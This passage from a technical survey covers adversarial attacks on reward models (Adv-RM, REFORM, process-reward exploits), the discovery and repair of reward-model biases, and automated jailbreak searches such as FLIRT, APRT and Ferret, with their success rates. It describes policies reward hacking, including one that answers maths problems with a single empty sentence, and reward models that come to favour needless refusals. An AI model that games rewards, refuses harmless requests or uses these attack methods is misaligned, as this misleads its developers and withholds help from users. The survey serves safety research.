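The two reward models can also disagree because the second one is wrong. An unusual but excellent answer that scores 1.0 with the target and −2.0 with the second model would earn the attacker a reward of 21, pass the filter, and enter the new training data as a rejected response. This risk seems moderate, since about a fifth of the attacks on the Nemotron models failed the human test, although some of those may have been ties. Having people check even a few hundred of the 1,000 pairs would show how often the automatic labels are wrong, and would cost little compared with 672 GPU-hours.

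### REFORM: steering a response one token at a time

REFORM (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*) finds a reward model's errors through controlled decoding, in which the reward model's scores guide a policy's choice of tokens. It doesn't require training an attacker by reinforcement learning. At each step, REFORM takes the policy's five most probable next tokens, uses the reward model to score the unfinished response with each one added, and picks a token that moves the score in the wrong direction.

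To find good responses that score too low, REFORM starts from a policy aligned with the preference data and steers it towards low reward. To find bad responses that score too high, it starts from a policy trained on the same data with the labels flipped and steers it towards high reward. Adv-RM searches only for overrated responses, but underrated ones also matter because training moves the policy away from good answers that the reward model scores low.

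In the first case, the method should choose the token with the lowest value of R − α · log π, where R is the score of the response so far, π the policy's probability for the token, and α the weight on fluency. Suppose that a user asks for help with something unsafe, the policy has begun a refusal with "That would be", and α is 0.5. The numbers are again invented, and four of the five candidates are enough to show the choice:

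| Next token | Probability | R | R − 0.5 · log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 0.70 | 1.2 | 1.38 |
| risky | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.69 |
| DANGEROUS | 0.04 | −0.8 | 0.81 |
| dang | 0.005 | −0.5 | 2.15 |

The method picks the word in capitals, and the refusal continues from there. The refusal keeps the same meaning, but its score drops by two points. The fragment "dang" would also lower the score, but the fluency term rules it out because it would make the sentence read badly.

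The 2025 paper prints this formula with a plus sign before the fluency term, but the sign should be a minus. Because the formula is minimised, a plus would favour improbable tokens, and in the example it would select "dang" with a value of −3.15. The version that Pathmanathan and Huang presented at an AAAI 2026 workshop has the minus sign. The minus also agrees with the code in the 2025 paper's appendix, which adds the token's probability to the negated reward. The code differs slightly from both formulas in that it converts the five rewards into probabilities, adds the policy's own probabilities and draws a token at random from the result, so the best candidate is the most likely choice but not a certain one.

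To find a bad response, the method searches for the highest value of R + α · log π. Suppose the flipped policy is complying with a request for something illegal and is about to write an incriminating word. The correct spelling has a probability of 0.60 and would bring the reward score to 0.4, while a misspelling has a probability of 0.10 and would bring it to 2.5. The combined values are 0.14 and 1.35, so the method chooses the misspelling. In a real example from the paper, a harmful answer full of misspellings scored 6.0, while the response that the dataset marks as preferred scored 3.4.

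The reward model was trained on complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones are unreliable. These scores can make the search miss an error, but they cannot make it report an error that the reward model does not make, because the method is supposed to check every finished response before using it. The check requires a good variant to score below the original pair's rejected response, and a bad variant to score above the preferred one.

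Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random rewording and with prompting a language model to rewrite responses along attributes such as harmfulness. These simpler methods found overrated bad responses but mostly failed to find underrated good ones. REFORM found both, though it missed some of the overrated bad responses. It would have found more of them if the policy had proposed ten or more tokens at each step, but the text would have been less readable. Pathmanathan and Huang kept the limit at five to avoid training on nonsense.

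### Which pairs REFORM repairs, and how well

REFORM runs this search on only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss, which are the pairs the reward model already ranks correctly with the most confidence. A loss of 0.01, for example, means that the preferred response scores about 4.6 points higher. Such pairs have almost no effect on the reward model by the end of training, but Pathmanathan and Huang choose them because earlier work on data poisoning found that low-loss examples strongly influence what a reward model learns. The choice may also help because a small change of wording that overturns a 4.6-point lead reveals a serious error. They report no comparison with a random 5% of pairs, so it is unclear how much the selection contributes.

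Each selected pair can yield two new ones. One pairs the underrated good variant with the original rejected response, and the other pairs the original preferred response with the overrated bad variant. The training set for Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data grew by 10%, from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, which is two new pairs for every selected one. PKU BeaverTails, a second safety dataset, grew in the same proportion. If the method had discarded the variants that failed to reverse the ranking, the increase should have been smaller, because the search did not always succeed. Either the filter was looser in practice than described, or the published sizes are upper limits.

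The new reward model has to be trained from scratch, because fine-tuning the original on only the new pairs cut its accuracy on unmodified BeaverTails test pairs from 68.75% to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. A fully retrained model ranked 67.0% of the same pairs correctly. On the Helpful–Harmless data, full retraining lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 62.7%. With 512 test pairs, these drops from full retraining amount to nine pairs and three pairs, too few to distinguish from chance.

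To measure robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model alter the good responses in the test set in four ways: padding them with unnecessary words, capitalizing harmful words, repeating them, and misspelling them. They then measured how far the share of correctly ranked pairs fell. The version published at ACL in July 2026 reports that robustness improved by an average of 35–45% across the two datasets and two reward models, built on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. But results for capitalization were slightly worse after the repair.

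These gains are real, but the test setup somewhat favours REFORM. Its search tends to produce verbose, misspelt and oddly capitalised text, so three of the four alterations resemble its training examples. The original reward models were also weak, ranking under 70% of ordinary pairs correctly, and a weak reward model has more errors to find. Policies using best-of-16, PPO and DPO (direct preference optimisation, here trained on pairs that the reward model had labelled) were as harmless as before or slightly more so, as scored by a Gemini model.

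### When a "good" response is not good

REFORM's labels depend on the assumption that steering changes a response's wording but not its class. A refusal must still be a refusal after the reward model has been used to steer it, and refusing must have been the better answer to begin with. Pathmanathan and Huang tested the first condition by asking Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 whether the variants were still as harmless or as harmful as the originals, and for the most part they were.

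The second part is harder to guarantee, as the paper's own examples show. In one, the user asks for help with a cyberattack on a bank. Both responses in the dataset comply, and the reward model scores them at 3.3 and 2.1. REFORM's variant, a refusal in erratic capitals, scores −1.2. This is a serious error, and the correction is plainly right, since a clumsy refusal is better than either compliant answer.

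In another example, the user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The preferred response suggests glitter and confetti, and the rejected one suggests cat litter and crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction. REFORM's "good" variant is a rambling, misspelt refusal, which it treats as better than the rejected response. A person might also prefer the refusal to the vitamins, but the glitter is clearly the best answer, and a reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to favour refusing harmless requests. A needless refusal would easily pass the checks by Gemini and GPT-4, because they concerned harmfulness.

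Other examples from the same paper suggest the opposite effect. The original reward model gave −19.6 to a factual answer about what crack cocaine is and −11.2 to sensible advice for an official facing an ethical dilemma. After the repair, the scores were 6.1 and 9.0, while instructions for robbing a petrol station stayed negative. In these cases, REFORM seems to have removed a general penalty on sensitive subjects. Hand-picked examples cannot show which effect is more common. Scoring responses to harmless requests on sensitive subjects before and after the repair would settle this, and the safety part of RewardBench already contains such prompts.

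Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the variants before training, which would remove most of these doubts. This would also make the method less appealing, although the amount of labeling is manageable, at about 4,250 new pairs for the smaller dataset.

### Robustness to one attack and to others

Adv-RM's repaired reward models withstood Adv-RM's own attack, and REFORM's passed a test that resembled their training data. Neither result shows how a repaired reward model would withstand a different search. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that nobody had tested Adv-RM's repaired models against standard attacks. They ran such tests for their own forms of adversarial training, on both reward models and models that rank search results.

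Their attacks on reward models take a rejected response and edit it step by step until it outscores the preferred one. At each step a search tries 256 edited versions and keeps the best 16, for up to 512 steps. The edits may be simple changes to characters and words, token swaps chosen with the help of the reward model's gradients, or swaps for words that another language model considers plausible in context. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good response and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters after different kinds of training:

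| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against one attack helps most against that attack and only partly against the others. Training against several kinds gives the best overall protection, but plausible swaps still succeed 97% of the time. The success rates understate the progress because the search has a very large budget. Against the model trained on several kinds of attack, plausible swaps needed 83 steps on average instead of 49, and simple edits needed 276 instead of 98. A policy in training has a limited budget, so making an error harder to reach helps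 even if the error remains.

Tamber and colleagues then trained policies against the hardened reward models. A judge model preferred these policies to ones trained against an ordinary reward model, by 46% to 43% with a weak KL penalty and by 46% to 39–40% with a stronger one. The advantage is small but statistically significant. The policies also stayed closer to their starting point. The most heavily hardened reward model predicted held-out preferences slightly less accurately than the ordinary one but produced better policies.

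### Attacks on models that score reasoning steps

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Developers use them mainly in mathematics, to choose among solutions and as a reward in training. Answers are easy to check there, so an experimenter can recognise an overrated solution without a second reward model or an assumption about the policy.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tried two kinds of search on the same models. The first used gradients to find a string of up to 100 tokens that raises the score of a flawed solution. On a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, the string raised the average score of eight solutions not used in the search from 0.31 to 0.92. The gain was only 0.06 on a Skywork model with 7 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which takes the lowest step score as the score of the solution,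 the string lowered the score.

The second search was ordinary reinforcement learning. The team trained a small policy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, using only the process reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With the Qwen model, which had resisted the first attack, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. Its lowest step score was high because that sentence contains nothing false.

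The evidence of exploitation is that reward rose without any rise in accuracy. Low accuracy alone would show little, because AIME would be too hard for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters under almost any reward. For the Skywork model, Tiwari and colleagues also estimated how much of the gain in reward came from style. Training had raised the average reward on held-out problems from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording the solutions without changing the mathematics lowered it to 0.472, which removed 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain did not come from better mathematics either, since the answers were still wrong.

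The Qwen result shows how a restricted search can miss a reward model's errors. The first search could only add tokens to an existing flawed solution, so it could not have found that an almost empty solution scores best. Adv-RM's attacker writes whole responses without this restriction, but REFORM chooses among five likely tokens at each step and will miss errors on responses unlike anything its policies would write.

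Adv-RM's examples lacked variety. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) used a search designed to find varied attacks. The search starts from a correct solution to a school mathematics problem and makes edits that make the final answer wrong. It sorts the edits into a grid of 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds and five sizes of edit, and keeps the most successful edit in each cell instead of only the best overall. An edit counts as an exploit if it makes the answer wrong and the score still rises.

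On the Qwen model, the search found 44 exploits when the solution's score was the mean of its steps, and one when it was the minimum. Nearly all of them used padding. If a solution has k steps with a mean score of r, then adding m steps with a mean score of u changes the overall mean by

m / (k + m) · (u − r)

If a solution's four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the last of them wrong, their mean is 0.75. Adding four harmless steps that each score 0.95 raises the mean by 4/8 · 0.20 = 0.10, to 0.85, while the minimum stays at 0.3. The padding need not argue for the wrong answer, since empty filler worked just as well in a control experiment. Using the minimum prevents padding from raising the score, but it is also why the single empty sentence earned such a high reward for the policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained. In Shihab and Afrin's test, the minimum was also less effective on harder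 problems, with 19 exploits, though the largest raised the score by only 0.02.

Shihab and Afrin then repaired the Qwen model by training it on the varied collection of exploits, and attacked it again on problems held out of the repair. They could exploit 8 of 54 problems before the repair and 2 to 4 afterwards, depending on the run. The worst remaining exploit was more than half as large as the worst original one. They also tried repairing the model with randomly chosen attacks, with every attack in the grid, and with only the strongest attacks. All three did at least as well as the varied collection, while training on clean solutions alone had no effect. The benefit therefore came from training on attacks, and how the attacks were found made no measurable difference.

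That result probably does not carry over to Adv-RM. With 25 cells, trying everything takes little compute, and a random search soon finds the padding. In the much larger space of whole responses, the simpler attacks that Bukharin and colleagues tried failed most of the time, so a developer using them would have few errors to train on. It makes sense to start with simple attacks and train an attacker once they stop finding anything.

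A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of cells repaired cannot alone limit the severity of the worst remaining error, because that error may lie in a cell the search never reached. In a simulated grid of 576 cells with known errors, repairing 96% of the cells left a worst error 62% as large as the original maximum. With only one cell unrepaired, the worst error was still 15% of the original maximum. A guarantee would require knowing how far any possible attack lies from one already tested and how quickly the reward model's error can change over that distance. Nobody can yet measure either for ordinary text. When Adv-RM's attack stops succeeding after two rounds, this shows only that the reward model has become robust to that attacker, which uses that second reward model as a check.

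## Searching for a reward model's biases in plain language

Adv-RM and REFORM find individual responses that a reward model misjudges, but someone has to read them to work out what they have in common. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for the common feature directly. Their method produces short descriptions, such as "triple spaces between words", and measures how strongly the reward model favours responses that fit each one. A developer can write training data to counter a bias or watch for it in a policy's output.

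### Measuring a bias with matched pairs

An attribute, in this method, is a feature that can be described in words and that a response either has or lacks. To measure it, Wang and colleagues use pairs of responses to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, only in the attribute. If y₁ is the version with attribute A and y₀ the version without it, the strength of the reward model's bias is the average difference in reward:

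R(A) = average of [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)]

A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the same pairs. It gives preferences instead of scores, so its result is a win rate:

J(A) = average of J(x, y₁, y₀)

Here J(x, y₁, y₀) is 1 if the judge prefers the version with the attribute, 0 if it prefers the other, and 0.5 for a tie. The attribute is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. Suppose adding the attribute changes the reward by 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5 in four pairs, and the judge calls one pair a tie and prefers the version without the attribute in the other three. R(A) is then 1.0 and J(A) is 0.125, so the attribute is a bias even though the reward model preferred the version without it in one pair. But if the judge also tends to prefer responses with the attribute, J(A) will be above 0.5 and the search will discard the attribute.

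A simpler method would compare ordinary responses with and without the attribute, much as OpenAI did in its goblin audit. That requires enough natural examples, and it cannot separate the attribute's effect from the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. Matched pairs solve both problems if the rewrite changes only the attribute. A language model adds the attribute to a sampled response, with instructions to keep everything else the same, including the tone, approximate length and any mistakes. Most sampled responses lack the attribute, so Wang and colleagues save money by using the original as y₀. If the original already has it, both versions do, and the measured difference shrinks.

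This shortcut also means that only one side of each pair has been through the rewriter, which may introduce unintended changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) compared single rewrites with rewrites of rewrites and found significantly different estimates of how much an attribute affects the reward. Wang and colleagues reduce the risk by using rewriters from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the later tests. This catches changes specific to one rewriter, but not changes that all three make.

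### From a typo to triple spaces

A reward model's preferences can depend on the subject, so the search runs separately on 20 handwritten topics, such as requests for a how-to guide or for the assistant's opinion on politics. For each topic, a language model writes the prompts, and six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer them. The reward model scores the answers, and another language model proposes attributes that might explain the scores.

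The instructions for this step do not mention reward models, since the language model might otherwise just list biases described in its training data. Wang and colleagues also reverse the scores, so that the answers the reward model rated highest appear to be the worst. This prompts the language model to look for faults in them. Merging similar proposals leaves 64 candidate biases.

In each round, the search measures the candidates on 16 or 32 prompts, using only one rewriter to save money. It drops up to 40% of them for low reward differences, then up to 30% of the rest for high judge win rates. It then keeps the 16 candidates closest to the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on this frontier if no other does at least as well on both measures and better on one. A language model writes four variations on each of the 16, and the next round selects from both the variations and the originals.

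After five rounds, Wang and colleagues validate 10 candidates on new prompts with all three rewriters. Each candidate must pass significance tests for both the reward model and the judge, corrected for the number of candidates. The researchers then remove duplicates and keep only the candidates that people would find undesirable.

The triple-space bias began with a single sampled response that contained a typo. The table shows how the attribute changed from step to step:

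| Step | Attribute | Reward difference | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Words set apart by extra spaces | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model rightly penalised the first two attributes, so a search that kept only the highest reward differences would probably have dropped them. The Pareto rule can keep such candidates because their judge win rates were so low. Doubled words had a win rate of 0.00, the lowest possible, so only another candidate with a win rate of zero could have removed them from the frontier. The last step lowered the reward somewhat but made the fault clearer. These numbers come from small batches. On the final test set, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.00 to 1.27, depending on the rewriter, with a judge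 win rate of 0.02.

Wang and colleagues then measured the same attribute on all 20 topics. Triple spaces clearly raised the reward on 11 topics, by as much as 2.37 for people seeking confirmation of a conspiracy theory, and clearly lowered it on seven, by as much as 3.68 for workplace emails. The plain average over the 20 topics is about 0.07, so a test on an even mixture of prompts would have found almost no effect.

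### The biases of Skywork-V2-8B

These results are for Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On unseen prompts, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge, under a test that requires the effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. Some of the others failed because the judge did not prefer answers without them. For instance, ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9, but the judge showed no preference either way.

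The table gives six of the ten, with ranges across the three rewriters. The last column is the share of the sampled responses that already had the attribute.

| Attribute | Topic | Reward difference | Judge win rate | Already present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Uncited quotation from a named official | Made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1.6% |
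| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 | 10.2% |
| Praise of vigilance as responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | 0.24 to 1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 | 33.1% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 | 6.0% |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical requests | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 5.5% |

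The last of these matters for safety. In the published examples, the original response is a plain refusal, and the rewritten one adds hints about what gives people away. The evidence for this bias is uneven, though, because the judge slightly preferred one rewriter's versions.

Some of the measured differences may partly reflect length. Many of the published examples start from a very short refusal, and adding the advice about mental health to "I can't help with that" lengthens the response from 5 words to 18. The reward model may give very short answers lower scores. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead would show how much of the effect comes from the advice itself.

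The search can also find a narrow instance of a broader bias. After it found the uncited quotations, Wang and colleagues wrote a more general attribute by hand: specific, subtly false details about an event that never happened. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, about twice as much as the quotations, with a judge win rate of 0.156. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model therefore predicts a 93% chance that people prefer a response with the invented details. Wang and colleagues suggest that this bias may be one reason language models become more convincing during RLHF without becoming more accurate.

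### Does the evolutionary loop help?

Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tested 320 candidates. The deepest ran for five rounds with four variations of each surviving candidate, another ran for three rounds with eight, and the flat search tested all 320 at once. They scored each search by adding up the reward differences of the biases it found, counting a bias for less if it resembled a stronger one. For example, if two biases have reward differences of 2.0 and 1.5 and a similarity of 0.8, the score is 2.0 + 1.5 · (1 − 0.8) = 2.3.

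The deepest search did best and the flat one did worst, and the trend was roughly the same across the six topics that produced any biases. But each configuration ran only once, so the ranking could be partly luck.

A separate test of recall gives a better reason to expect the loop to help. Wang and colleagues planted biases for three easily detected attributes (openings such as "Sure", section headers and lists) and checked whether the first step, before any evolution, would propose them. It often did, even when random noise almost hid the planted signal, which suggests that it partly lists whatever varies among the responses, regardless of their scores. It did best when a fair share of the responses had the attribute and a fair share did not. These results are rough because each condition had only ten trials. But no sampled response had triple spaces, so the first step was very unlikely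 to propose them, and the search found them only through mutation.

Wang and colleagues conclude that they have not found every bias, but that they probably missed none that were obvious and widespread. The planted attributes were all simple formatting features, so the test is weaker evidence about subtler faults such as flattery.

### Training against named biases

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use named biases to repair reward models. They train a language model, the explainer, to look at two responses and say which behaviours made the reward model prefer one of them. An explanation is rewarded when adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response raises that response's score and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers that one's score. On one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. Because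 more than half still failed, the edits are still needed to check the explanations.

To find biases, He and colleagues run the explainer on 50 pairs. They keep a behaviour only if it passes both tests and comes from a pair where the reward model disagreed with the human preference. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this gives six biases, including padding, prestigious-sounding language, repetition of the user's own details and precise statements of uncertainty.

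The repair leaves the preferred response in an ordinary preference pair alone and adds the bias to the rejected one. GPT-4o does the rewriting, and a separate call to it checks that the bias is present and that the preferred response is still better. Between 528 and 811 pairs per reward model survived the checks. He and colleagues mixed them with an equal number of ordinary pairs, fine-tuned each reward model, and compared it with a copy trained on the same total number of ordinary pairs. Each cell gives the accuracy of the original, the copy trained on ordinary data and the targeted repair:

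| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench (general ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

More than half of the gain on RewardHackBench came from the extra training alone. For the two weaker reward models, naming the biases added 2.5 to 3.1 points on RewardHackBench and 4.4 to 5.3 on JudgeBiasBench. For the Skywork model, which was already the strongest, it added less than half a point on either benchmark. These benchmark results don't show whether a policy trained against the repaired reward models would behave better.

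Training on the new pairs could also overcorrect, because the named bias appears only in rejected responses. A reward model could learn to penalize even honest statements of uncertainty, as strong reward models already tend to do.

### Removing a bias without retraining

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured known biases in five reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B. All five scored a confident wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. The models also favoured certain positions in a list of answers. An older model favoured long answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

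Fein and colleagues correct such biases inside the reward model without retraining it. They take the internal activations just before the final score for examples with the feature (long correct answers, say) and for examples without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. For every new response with activation h, the correction subtracts the part that lies along this direction:

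h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p

With α = 1, the correction removes that part completely. Suppose two equally good answers have components of 3 and 1 along the length direction, and each unit adds 0.5 to the reward. Without the correction, the longer answer scores 1.0 higher just because of its length. The correction removes this difference.

This reduced the biases for length and uncertainty in all five models, and the position bias in three. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, with all the corrections combined. In best-of-64 sampling, the length correction improved win rates on general prompts for four of the five reward models, and average accuracy in mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

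The right correction strength differs between models. In a test of whether reward models prefer high stated confidence only for correct answers, full correction raised the correlation for one Skywork model from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-V2-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because it removed useful information about confidence along with the bias.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, and then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and Skywork-V2-8B did so in 31%. Removing a single direction could not reduce this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. A preference for the writing styles of particular language models also remained. The correlations were weak on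 average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

### When one bias replaces another

Even a successful correction for one bias can shift the policy toward another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama policy against Skywork-V2-8B using GRPO, with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

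Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to a link between the two biases. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the reward model already scores confident answers higher. Some of the accuracy may have been lost simply because shorter answers leave less room for reasoning. Either way, measuring only the length of the answers would have missed the harm the penalty did.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably tell a real repair from one that has replaced one bias with another, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response, because the outcome depends on what the policy writes after optimisation. They recommend running best-of-n or a short period of reinforcement learning with the repaired reward model, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported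 results to rule out that one bias had replaced another. When they retested the length correction from *One Bias After Another*, it still improved true quality for four of the five reward models.

### Will a policy learn the bias at all?

A bias in the reward model does no harm if the policy never writes anything that triggers it, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples. Wang and colleagues raise this objection themselves, since some of the biases they found may involve text unlike what a policy usually writes. If a policy produces triple spaces in one response in ten million, a training run of a million responses has only about a 10% chance of including any.

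Other experiments give the objection some support. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a reward and then trained policies on it. The policies learned to exploit biases towards certain words and towards self-praise, but did not exploit the planted bias in two other settings. The paper attributes this to the behaviour being rare in those settings, and says it might need much longer training to appear. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a reward model learned to favour a particular kind of response whenever a document contained a trigger. By the paper's measure, only 17–23% of this preference reached the final policy.

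Wang and colleagues reply that it is hard to predict which biases will surface during optimisation, so knowing about many of them is useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports this. It shows that some wrong rankings are harmless or even helpful to policy-gradient training, and proposes accuracy measures that account for the harm of each error. These measures usually predict a policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak. Policies can also end up writing text far from their usual output, like the policy in the previous section that learned to answer mathematics problems with a single empty sentence.

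The objection is strong for triple spaces and much weaker for most of the other biases. Seven of the ten confirmed attributes appeared in more than 1% of the sampled responses, and the praise of vigilance appeared in a third, so training would have plenty of examples to reinforce. Those samples came from six open models, so a developer should repeat the count on the policy about to be trained and first repair the biases that are both common there and strongly rewarded. Rare biases can often be left to monitoring, which for triple spaces takes only a simple text search. Some methods also look for new penalties while the policy trains.

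## Searching for prompts that break the policy alone

The previous two sections covered searches for responses that a reward model misjudges. Most automated red teaming instead searches for prompts that make a language model answer harmfully. Usually an attacker model writes the prompt, a target model answers it, and an evaluator model decides whether the answer counts as a failure. The evaluator can be a classifier, a judge or a reward model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the evaluator counts as failures.

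A fixed list of test prompts can understate this risk, because a real attacker keeps changing the prompt until one works. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi (2026) optimised prompts to increase an evaluator's danger score, and the average for Qwen 3 8B rose from 0.09 to 0.79.

### Learning from earlier successes

The simplest way to make a search adaptive is to show the attacker what has worked so far. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gave a small language model a few handwritten attack prompts as examples and asked it for another. If the new prompt made the target model produce something unsafe, it could replace one of the examples, and the attacker then wrote its next prompt from the updated set, without any change to its weights.

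Much depends on which example the new prompt replaces. Mehrabi and colleagues mainly attacked image generators. The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion after 1,000 attempts, averaged over three sets of starting examples:

| Rule for updating the examples | Attack success | Unique prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the oldest | 54.2% | 40.3% |
| Replace the newest | 63.1% | 94.2% |
| Replace the lowest-scoring, if the new prompt scores higher | 85.2% | 57.1% |
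| Choose new examples once, from an initial batch of prompts | 33.6% | 97.8% |

Replacing the oldest example soon removes all the handwritten ones, and the search can drift from its original aim. Replacing the newest keeps all but one of the handwritten examples. Replacing the lowest-scoring example gives the most successes, but the attacker tends to find one strong prompt and repeat it. Against a version of Stable Diffusion with stronger safety measures, this rule succeeded 90.8% of the time, but only 30.8% of the prompts were unique. Adding a bonus for dissimilar examples made the prompts more varied but less successful. The method also worked against a language model. Amazon later adapted it to look for both harmful answers and needless refusals in its own models, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025).

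*Automated Progressive Red Teaming* (APRT; Jiang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) goes further and retrains the attacker after each round. One model writes new harmful requests, and a second rewrites each request in several ways to hide its intent. Two evaluators score the target's answers for safety and helpfulness. An attack counts only if the answer is both unsafe and useful, which excludes vague or irrelevant replies. The second model then trains on some of the successful rewrites, chosen to favour requests that were hard to disguise, because training on every success would mostly repeat attacks it can already produce.

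This attacker broke Llama-2 after one round of training but took several to break Llama-3. By the end, human raters judged that 54% of the attacks on Llama-3-8B had produced an answer that was both unsafe and useful. Prompts that had worked on Llama-3 also worked 50% of the time against GPT-4o and 39% of the time against Claude 3.5.

Ferret keeps its prompts varied with an archive, much like the grid that Shihab and Afrin used for process reward models. The design comes from the earlier method Rainbow Teaming. *RedTWIZ* (2025) adapted Ferret's archive for attacks on coding assistants, using a grid of 100 cells that crosses ten categories of harm with ten styles of attack. The search rewrites a stored prompt to fit another category and style and keeps only the best prompt in each cell, so the prompts can't all end up in one category. It can still miss any kind of attack that the grid does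 not distinguish.

Pala, Toh and colleagues sped up this search in *Ferret* by writing several new versions at each step and ranking them with a scoring function. They report that, with a reward model as the scoring function, the search achieved an attack success rate of 95%, which is 46% higher than Rainbow Teaming's, and took 15.2% less time to reach 90%.

### Exploration, exploitation and collapse

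Every adaptive search has to divide its attempts between attacks that have already worked (exploitation) and attacks it has little data on (exploration). Suppose there are two kinds of attack, A and B. After many attempts, the search estimates that A works 40% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. It has tried B only a few times and estimates that it works 20% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. B actually works 60% of the time.

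A search that always picks the higher estimate will never try B again. Thompson sampling, a standard remedy, draws a random value from each bell curve and tries the attack with the higher draw. At first, the search tries B about 17% of the time. After ten or so attempts, B's estimate will probably have risen well above A's, and the search will switch to B. If both standard deviations were ten times smaller, B's draw would almost never be the higher one, and the search would stay with A.

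Staying with one kind of attack is a form of collapse, and it can be a problem even when that attack is the best one. A developer who wants to make a policy safer needs varied examples, because they would learn little about attack B from 400 variants of attack A.

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, applied Thompson sampling to a far larger choice. Their starting point was WildTeaming, a method that combines harmful requests with tactics for disguising them. The collection contains 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics, so there are about 672 million ways to combine one of each. WildTeaming picks at random. Zymet and colleagues had 10,000 attempts per experiment and used a small neural network to choose them:

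1. The search draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic.
2. An embedding model turns each text into numbers, which the search compresses to ten per text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
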